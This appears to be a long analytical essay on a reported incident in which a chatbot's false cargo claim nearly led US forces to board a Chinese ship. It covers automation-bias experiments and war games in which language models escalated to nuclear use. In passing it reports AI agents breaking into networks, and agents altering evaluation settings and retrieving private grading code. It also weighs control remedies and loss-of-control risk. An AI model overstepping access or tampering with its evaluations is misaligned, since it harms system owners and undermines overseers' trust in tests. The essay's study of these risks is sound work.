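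In their Guardian article, as Slashdot summarised it, they argued that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. In an interview on 1 October, Gebru said that company leaders market their products as "all-knowing" instead of discussing how faulty those products are, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She also accused them of lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

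Her argument about reliability is stronger than her argument about motives and does not depend on it. Language models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods, which in military intelligence can put armed people in the wrong place. Sellers who exaggerate what the models can do make users less likely to check the answers. The military should therefore not rely on a model's unchecked answer when lives are at stake, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship illustrates.

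This argument doesn't rule out analysts using language models. People make similar errors without them, as American intelligence officers did in 1993 when they wrongly accused the Yinhe of carrying chemical weapons ingredients. A fair test would compare how many errors analysts make with and without a language model, and how many of those errors their colleagues catch. Nobody has published such figures for the Pentagon's systems. An analyst could also use a chatbot to find documents and then read them, which is much safer than asking it for a conclusion.

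An unreliable AI system can still be powerful. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that have surpassed human performance on advanced mathematics problems yet sometimes fail at problems for schoolchildren. A system can therefore be able to break into a company's network and still be wrong about a ship's cargo. This combination may encourage misplaced trust, because people who have seen a chatbot do something brilliant have less reason to expect an elementary mistake.

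Gebru's argument about motives is harder to test. In a podcast interview in November, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that companies had intensified their apocalyptic language because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public. She then said they were using the same language as an excuse not to sell the shares. Either outcome would fit her explanation, so neither can confirm it. Hayes and Houser likewise suspect that calls for a slowdown benefit the companies financially. They may be right, but a warning can be true even if people profit from it. Company profits also don't easily explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

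Houser, Ball and Hiltzik all published after CNN's article, but they argue mainly from the break-ins, the extinction estimates and the industry's interests. Their articles are therefore evidence of a wider distrust of extinction warnings, not of how people reacted to the ship incident.

Another of Bender's arguments works against some people on her own side. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) wrote in January that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. If so, one "AI" product's failure is weak evidence about another. The chatbot that misread the cargo and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both based on language models, but the chatbot answered a question, while the agents carried out long tasks with access to tools, so nobody can learn much about the agents from the chatbot's mistake.

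### Torres and the call for a shutdown

Torres goes further than the other critics and wants companies to shut the systems down immediately. The 3 October article supports this with a long list of alarming events, including the break-ins, an Iran-linked group's use of Claude to compile information on US warships, AI-assisted surveillance and the creation of new viruses. Torres calls the ship incident "even more terrifying" than the incidents with agents.

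Torres has written with Gebru about the ideology of the AI industry, and Hayes cites their joint work. Yet Torres sees both rogue agents and misplaced trust as reasons to stop, rather than treating rogue agents as a distraction. Torres also believes that even a superintelligent system its makers considered safe would probably lead to human extinction. The critics who wrote about the ship therefore agreed that the industry was behaving badly, but disagreed about whether its products could escape human control.

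A shutdown would prevent another chatbot from misleading an analyst, but the ship incident by itself supports a much smaller step, such as a ban on sending unverified AI output to commanders. To justify shutting down every system, Torres needs to show that smaller steps would fail or that the listed dangers together outweigh the benefits of AI. The 3 October article contains little about those benefits, apart from some scorn for company leaders who promise to cure all diseases.

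### How much the ship shows about loss of control

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist who often writes about AI, disputed a similar argument of Gebru's about a week before CNN's report on the ship. They were not discussing the ship, so their replies bear only on the general debate.

The incident shows that misplaced trust in AI can bring armed forces close to a dangerous act, but it does not show that people are unlikely to lose control of AI. A hurried analyst might trust a chatbot's wrong answer whether or not more advanced systems will one day escape control, so the events CNN reported are about equally probable in either case. Someone who agreed with Hubinger on 17 September that the chance of extinction was 10 per cent should therefore keep their estimate close to 10 per cent. Someone who had put the chance at one in a thousand should not change that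 figure much either.

Thorne is more careful than Hayes on this point. He says that the debate about superintelligence deserves attention, but that its feared outcome depends on several large and unproven steps. AI systems would have to become generally intelligent, develop independent goals and gain control over the physical world. Misplaced trust requires none of these, which is a good reason to deal with it first. It is a weaker reason to ignore the break-ins, because they also happened, and so Biddle's preference for real dangers over imagined ones applies to them too.

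Counting incidents can't settle which danger is greater, either. The public knows about the ship because four people spoke to CNN about a secret operation, and similar errors may remain secret. AI companies and journalists have revealed many incidents with agents, but most seem to have done limited damage, while the ship error was a single case that could have killed people.

People who doubt the extinction forecasts have better arguments than the ship incident. Hiltzik quotes Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the US research institute RAND, who calls the forecasts "prophecies" because they all involve untestable assumptions. In 2025 Vermeer and his colleagues studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that each route would require human action and that anyone attempting it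 would face major constraints.

The fact that an AI system needs people to act for it is less reassuring after the ship incident. A system without weapons might still cause violence if people with weapons believed what it told them. The chatbot misled people by accident, as far as anyone knows, but a system pursuing a harmful goal could exploit the same habit of acting on unchecked answers. Misplaced trust would therefore make a loss of control more dangerous. A military that solved the problem of misplaced trust would also be better protected against rogue AI, although Hayes and Biddle present the two problems as competing for attention.

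### Whether one remedy could serve both

The proposals that commentators and politicians discussed in September would have worked very differently in the two cases.

| Remedy | The ship | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency switch that stops an AI system | No help, because the chatbot had already given its answer | Useful if someone had noticed the agents in time |
| An air gap around the system | No help, because a chatbot can make mistakes on an isolated network | Would probably have prevented it |
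| A human who makes the final decision | Already in place, and almost not enough | Useful only if the agents had needed permission to go further |
| An independent check before any serious step | Would probably have exposed the error early | Useful if the agents could not interfere with the check |
| A complete shutdown | Would have prevented this error but not similar human ones | Would have prevented it |

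Joshua Keating's article suggests that when most people picture the human who makes the final decision, they think of someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as real. He had independent grounds for doubt, because the system showed only a few missiles and ground radar did not confirm them. The commanders in 2026 are not known to have had any such independent evidence.

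Apart from a shutdown, an independent check is the only remedy in the table that would have helped substantially in both cases. For an intelligence report, a second person could trace each important claim to its original source before the report leaves the office. For an agent, software it cannot control could block it from entering any new network until a person approves. Both cases would also require a record of what the AI system received and produced.

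Such checks are harder to design for agents, which may interfere with them. According to OpenAI's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo is not known to have hidden or altered anything, so an honest colleague with access to the manifest might have caught its mistake. But a colleague checking the agents' work on a computer that the agents could alter could not have been sure that the evidence was intact.

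## Experiments on why people accept wrong answers from machines

Hayes treated the analyst's mistake as an example of a general human tendency to believe machines. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1990s, when they described it in pilots who relied too heavily on cockpit automation. Their experiments partly support Hayes. Many people accept wrong answers from machines, including some professionals working in their own field. But people also ignore correct answers from machines, and the results vary with participants' skill and what they stand to gain or lose.

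### Cognitive surrender

Hayes listed "cognitive surrender" among the harms AI already causes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, using questions with tempting wrong answers. In one well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

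In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. About a third of them worked alone, while the others could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80 per cent of the time.

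People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot scored 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80 per cent figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts people, so some participants would have chosen it without help. The fall in correct answers, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm, though this average includes people who never opened the chat.

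Two follow-up experiments tested conditions closer to those of an officer in a hurry. When Shaw and Nave allowed only 30 seconds per question, scores fell, but people were no more likely to adopt a wrong answer from the chatbot (72 per cent did so, against 75 per cent without a time limit). In the other experiment, participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20 per cent in the comparison group.

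People can therefore check more carefully when they have a reason to, but even these participants accepted most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. This matters for the military because an intelligence analyst may wait months to learn whether a report was right, or never find out.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recorded what participants thought before they saw any advice, which Shaw and Nave's chatbot study did not do. In a simple military task, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

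In this task, automation bias can be defined precisely as giving up a correct judgement in favour of the algorithm's mistake. For example, a participant correctly identifies a friendly aircraft, then changes the answer to "enemy" because the algorithm wrongly labels it one. The opposite error, in which a participant who is wrong ignores correct advice from the algorithm, is called algorithm aversion.

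Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after receiving an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

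The experiment is weaker evidence of gullibility than it may seem, because changing an answer was often the right decision. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than chance, and the algorithm's advice was randomly right or wrong, so anyone who was guessing lost nothing by following it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn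 and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that training protected the cadets. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them. In the practice rounds they were much better than the civilians at recognising aircraft (77 per cent correct against 52 per cent). The analysis adjusts for practice scores but cannot adjust for every other difference between the groups. The civilians were also tested three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used chatbots.

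Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the number of rounds they count is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which participants received any advice from the algorithm. Their count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, so there was nothing to reject.

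### Professionals in their own field

Evidence on experienced professionals comes mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

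| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues had made up the suggestions, so the figures show how doctors respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

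*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, published in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent of them did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically important errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course had not made the physicians immune to the errors, but because all of them had taken it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

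Professionals can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it. The doctors with access had either disregarded good answers or not known how to get them.

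Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people can trust a machine too little and also check it too little. Participants gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, mainly because they overestimated their own information. But they also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If analysts behave the same way, they are least likely to investigate an AI's errors when it is confident.

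Studies disagree partly because they chose different participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, whereas all four of the others tested experts on tasks from their own work. This fits the effect of money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts reading mammograms and wrong suggestions still misled them badly.

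None of these studies tested intelligence analysts. The analyst who asked about the ship was a professional doing a real job, which probably gave some protection against accepting a wrong answer, but the medical results suggest that nobody should depend on it.

### How an error gains authority

Several things could have made the claim about the cargo more convincing as it was passed from the chatbot to the commanders. Researchers have tested some of them, while others are still conjecture.

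The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording, the most obvious candidate explanation, increases automation bias. Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot settle the question either, because their chatbot always worded its answers confidently. In the nearest thing to a test, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a chatbot made people more confident in its answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

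The effect of expressing doubt has better support. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Public accounts of the ship incident do not mention whether the chatbot or the intelligence report expressed any doubt. The correct conclusion from the available intelligence may have been that nobody knew what the ship carried. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people were less willing to give that kind of answer after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

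*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The commanders presumably read the conclusion about nuclear parts before they saw any of the evidence, if they saw the evidence at all.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. Officers in another part of the world cannot look inside a ship's containers the way a doctor can look at a scan again. The surest way to check the cargo was to board the ship, which the commanders were preparing to do.

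Schuler and Ynet both suggested that the familiar report format made the error seem authoritative. None of the experiments described here tested this, but there is a good argument for it. Before chatbots, a report in the standard format normally took a trained analyst time to write, so the format was a rough sign that somebody had done the work. A chatbot can put any claim, true or false, into the same format in seconds. Readers who still take the format as a sign of careful work will trust reports that nobody has checked. Researchers could test this by comparing how officers respond to the same false claim in a chatbot's reply and in a formatted report.

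The format also hid the use of AI from the report's readers. It is unclear whether a label would have made them more careful. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from an extensively tested and trained human analyst, so presenting a chatbot's claim as an analyst's work might increase trust in it. The West Point cadets, however, changed about as many answers after AI advice (6.5 per cent) as after human advice (6.1 per cent).

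The cadets paid more attention to reliability. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. For officers like them, labelling a report as written with AI's help might be less useful than stating how often the system is wrong.

### An illustration with 10,000 manifests

Even a fairly accurate source can give mostly false alarms when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

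Suppose that one of 10,000 ships' manifests belongs to a ship carrying weapons. A checker, human or software, always flags that manifest but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 100. It therefore raises about 101 alarms, of which one is true. A commander who hears that the checker judges 99 per cent of manifests correctly might feel ready to board any ship it flags, although the chance that such a ship carries weapons is only about 1 per cent.

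Now a second checker, equally accurate but using entirely separate information, examines the 101 flagged ships. It confirms the one carrying weapons and wrongly flags about one of the 100 harmless ships. That leaves about two ships under suspicion, one of which carries weapons.

The second check catches far fewer false alarms if it uses the same source as the first. Suppose 90 of the 100 false alarms came from mistranslated messages. A second checker who reads the same translations will repeat all 90 mistakes, even if they are careful and have never spoken to the first checker.

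| Checks | Ships still under suspicion | Chance that one of them carries weapons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | About 101 | About 1% |
| Two checks with separate information | About 2 | About 50% |
| Two checks that share a source responsible for 90 of the false alarms | About 91 | About 1% |
| Three checks with separate information | About 1 | About 99% |

This also happened without AI in the Belgrade embassy bombing, where checking several databases did not help because all of them were out of date. For the ship, asking the chatbot again or asking a colleague to read the finished report would have been a similarly weak check. Photographs of the loading or records from the port of departure would have been better, provided the original claim did not come from them.

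The result also depends on how rare weapons cargoes are among the ships analysts examine. If they look only at ships already under suspicion, and one in 100 of those carries weapons, a single alarm from the same checker is right about half the time. Nobody outside the military knows how much reason there was to suspect this ship before the analyst consulted the chatbot.

Additional checks can also let weapons cargoes through, because checkers sometimes miss them. If two checkers each independently recognise 90 per cent of weapons cargoes and commanders act only when both agree, 19 per cent of these cargoes will get through. A military that fears missing a nuclear shipment may therefore accept many false alarms. This is reasonable if an alarm leads to further investigation, but much less so if it leads straight to an armed boarding.

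### From the laboratory to a command at war

Participants in these experiments saw wrong answers often, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's studies. An analyst's everyday chatbot is presumably right much more often, which may make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The laboratory results could therefore underestimate the problem. They could also overestimate it, because no participant expected a wrong answer to kill anyone, and officers planning an armed boarding have much stronger reasons to check.

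Wartime stress can lead people to trust a machine too little as well as too much. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, errors by the automated systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that those units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

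Experiments on individuals also cannot show how a claim becomes more believable as it moves through an organisation. Each officer who received the report about the ship could have assumed that someone else had checked it, without trusting a machine at all. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, partly because an organisation's procedures might require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who approved the procedures would be at fault.

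CNN's sources are not known to have said what procedure the analyst followed, or whether the analyst had any information that contradicted the chatbot. If the analyst did, the case closely resembles the aircraft experiments, in which people gave up a correct judgement. Otherwise, the analyst simply failed to look for such information. Keating's view that this was a clear case of automation bias is therefore plausible but unproven.

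## War games and the warning that AI could escalate a conflict

The news about the Chinese ship also revived the worry that AI systems might push a crisis towards violence through the actions they choose or recommend. In the short Semafor item of 20 September, Ruberry attributed the warning about careless adoption to unnamed "analysts", then mentioned a "related fear" that recent war games at Stanford University had "laid bare".

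The warning about careless adoption fits the ship incident well, but the war games are less obviously relevant. Jacquelyn Schneider's group at Stanford has run some games in which people play leaders whose forces use AI, and others in which language models play the leaders. Ruberry probably meant a game with human players that Joshua Keating had described three months earlier, since Keating's account dealt with miscalculation.

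### A Stanford game with human players

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for the news site Vox, Keating (2026) describes taking part in a war game in the autumn of 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. They played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who had to advise President Xi Jinping during a fictional crisis over Taiwan.

The crisis began when the United States announced a delivery of anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles to Taiwan. China ordered large military exercises, the United States sent an aircraft carrier, and a Chinese militia fired on an American helicopter. A Chinese naval commander then asked permission to switch on a new AI system, which could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and open fire. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody had used it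 in combat.

Keating's team switched the system on in a setting that required a human order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel without one, killing a number of Americans. Politicians in the United States called for retaliation, and the two countries came close to war. Every group of players chose the setting that required a human order and kept it however dangerous the crisis became.

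The malfunction was scripted, so the game is not evidence of how often such a system would fail. It is better evidence of how people behave. The players were willing to use an untested system in a crisis but unwilling to give up the final decision. Unlike the players, the officers in the ship incident never lost control of their forces.

An older game from Schneider's group may be more relevant to overconfident officers. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 people play through a nuclear crisis. Some teams learned that they could hack into the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. Teams' overconfidence in their own hacking was more dangerous than their fear of being hacked. Overconfidence encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively, whereas fear did not make them rush to use nuclear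 weapons.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Schneider and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders in fictional crises. The crises resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan, according to Hirsh (2025) in the Politico article *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. The models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Schneider later said that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" and that researchers did not know why, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

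Later researchers have kept the basic method. They write a description of a crisis and tell each model which country it leads. Each model replies with a move, either picked from a list or written in its own words. The researchers or their software work out the consequences, tell the models what happened and ask for the next move. Afterwards the researchers score how violent the moves were.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, is the most detailed recent example. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that somewhat resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios involved disputed territory or scarce resources, while others threatened a government's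 survival.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended move and secretly chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack, and notified only the model whose move it had changed.

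The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne had adapted from an "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. They saw only a description of each action, but Payne gave each one a score:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| -95 | Complete surrender |
| -5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to the starting position |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert |
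| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield |
| 850 | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack, for example on the enemy's cities |
| 1,000 | Full strategic nuclear war |

### What happened in Payne's games

The widely repeated claim that AI used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games comes from the fact that at least one side reached a score of 450 in 20 of the 21. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the 95 per cent is instead the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

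The games reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times simulated accidents escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions with a negative score, which ranged from a small concession to surrender. When a model took a nuclear step, its rival backed down only 25 per cent of the time. Payne (2026) wrote in *Shall we play a game?*, a post on his site, that the models showed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its effects.

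| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Games in which it reached 1,000 | Average error when predicting its rival's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 points too aggressive |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 55 points too aggressive |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both by accident) | 43 points too peaceful |

The 95 per cent figure makes the models look more uniform than they were, because it counts a game even if only one of the two sides reached 450. The percentages in the table imply that individual players reached that score in 32 of 42 cases, or about three-quarters.

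The order of the ladder is another problem because it places a threat of strategic attack, at 850, above the actual use of a tactical weapon. A count of games that reached 450 or more could therefore include some in which a model threatened a strategic attack but used no nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude wrote that such a threat would keep it "below actual nuclear use".

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline, and a test without one would have made it look safe. In scenarios without a deadline, it reached a score of 450 in only one of its six appearances and lost every game it played against another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it reached 450 all eight times and won six of the games. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 to 900.

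### A game in which the models avoided war

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, expected to see the same behaviour and at first did not. Their game was about two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. It appeared on 3 September, about two weeks before CNN's report, and had three versions:

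| Version | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each side set its own goals. | The sides avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. |
| 2 | Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. | The sides avoided war, without any demonstrations. |
| 3 | Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. | The models used nuclear weapons. |

League and Dawson suggest that escalation might come from the objectives in a game rather than from the models' own tendencies. They contrast this with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about how leaders calm a crisis.

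League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, either of which could have affected the results. Payne's models chose moves from a list, while League and Dawson's wrote their own, and Payne's scenarios gave the players more definite goals.

Payne's results partly support both explanations. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached a score of 850, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without exceeding 125. Since the scenario was the same, the choice of model must have mattered, unless the difference was due to chance. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently across scenarios, which suggests that the instructions mattered too.

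Some of those instructions seemed to encourage escalation. Claude, playing a rising power, noted that its scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. A model that behaved erratically in that role may have been following its instructions, so Payne's description of Gemini as a "madman" may partly describe the role it was assigned.

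### How far the results apply outside a game

In March, Semafor itself had warned in *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) against applying Payne's findings to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation, and Payne had not used the companies' best models. Ruberry's item six months later described a much less extreme situation, involving a ship and a cargo list.

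*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar objection. It argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation and that detailed scenarios, such as a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, would be better. More detail would make a game more realistic but would not remove the problem League and Dawson identified. A detailed scenario has more wording that could influence the model, so researchers would have to vary the wording and repeat the game many times.

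Chance could easily have affected the results of Payne's study because each pair of rivals played only six games, spread across different scenarios. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of GPT-5.2's change. The simplest test would be to run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

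The absence of human players is a more serious weakness. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. But unlike people playing a game, real leaders know that their decisions could kill millions. League and Dawson warn that war games push human players towards action too. If experienced officers had played Payne's scenarios and also used nuclear weapons in most games, the result would be stronger evidence about the game than about AI. One of the 2024 studies included national security experts and found the models more aggressive than the experts, but it used older models and a different scenario.

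Developers may also be able to reduce the problem. In his Vox article, Keating mentions researchers who got less escalatory suggestions from models by changing the models' instructions. This is encouraging for a military that controls how its staff use a model, but it also suggests that careless wording by a tired officer could make a model more aggressive.

Researchers also disagree about which conditions matter most. Schneider discussed the question on a War on the Rocks podcast three days after CNN's report. The episode notes, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), refer to models that escalate when the stakes become open-ended. League and Dawson saw escalation after they gave one side a definite objective, and GPT-5.2 escalated most when Payne gave it a definite end date. These observations may be compatible, but nobody has yet explained them all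 together.

The games are therefore good evidence that some language models will choose extreme violence in some simulated crises, but poor evidence of how often a model would do so in real use. The 95 per cent figure applies only to Payne's simulation.

### Choosing an action and reporting a fact

The war games with AI players tested which actions language models chose when researchers supplied the facts. In the Chinese ship incident, people chose the action after a chatbot gave them a false fact, so even perfect evidence that models tend to escalate would explain little about what happened.

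| Case | What the AI did | Who decided to use force |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford game with human players | Controlled ships' weapons | The players were supposed to, but the system fired without an order |
| Payne's games | Predicted the rival's moves and chose actions | The models, apart from simulated accidents |
| League and Dawson's games | Chose actions | The models |
| The Chinese ship | Identified the cargo | US commanders, who planned a boarding before officials cancelled it |

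As far as is known, CNN's sources did not say that the chatbot recommended a boarding, or that anyone asked it for a recommendation. Identifying cargo and advising on what to do next are separate tasks, and a chatbot could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a chatbot that always chose the most peaceful option in Payne's games could still have mistaken the cargo for nuclear parts.

An officer might receive two sentences from a chatbot, "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts" and "Board the ship before it reaches port". A colleague can check the claim about the parts against independent records, but no document can show whether the recommendation to board is right, because that depends partly on the cargo and partly on how much risk of a clash with China the United States should accept. Officials could disagree about that risk even if they agreed on every fact.

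False facts and overly aggressive advice need different safeguards. Tracing a claim to its source can expose a false fact, but it would not reveal that a model's advice was too aggressive. To judge the advice, a commander would need to see the alternatives the model rejected and know how it responds to different wordings of the question.

A false fact may also be harder to notice. An officer who reads "the AI recommends boarding" knows the recommendation came from a machine and can resist it. The officers who planned the interdiction may have thought they were relying entirely on their own judgement, and their plan might have been reasonable if the report had been true.

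Schneider seems to see the case in much the same way. Keating asked her about the ship for the later Transformer article, which quoted her on careless intelligence officers, not on her finding that models tend to escalate.

Other writers have described ways AI could lead to war that are closer to the ship incident. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, considers AI in the systems that watch for incoming missiles. Such a system could give leaders more time to decide, but it could also report an attack that is not happening, as the Soviet system did in 1983. In Keating's Vox article, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warns that an enemy could deliberately contaminate an AI system's data and push leaders into a quick decision on bad intelligence. Nobody has suggested that this happened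 with the ship, but an enemy who knew that commanders would act on a chatbot's unchecked claim would have a good reason to try it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Its author expects AI to raise the risk of war in other ways, including human miscalculation and the speed at which machines act. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry that AI could worsen people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. These arguments fit the ship incident better than Payne's results do, but they are mostly reasoning about what could happen, while Payne has data.

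### What could connect the games to the ship

A tendency to escalate could have contributed to the error if, as Brittiney V guessed, the chatbot favoured the most dramatic story available. That habit could produce both aggressive moves in a war game and alarming claims in an intelligence report.

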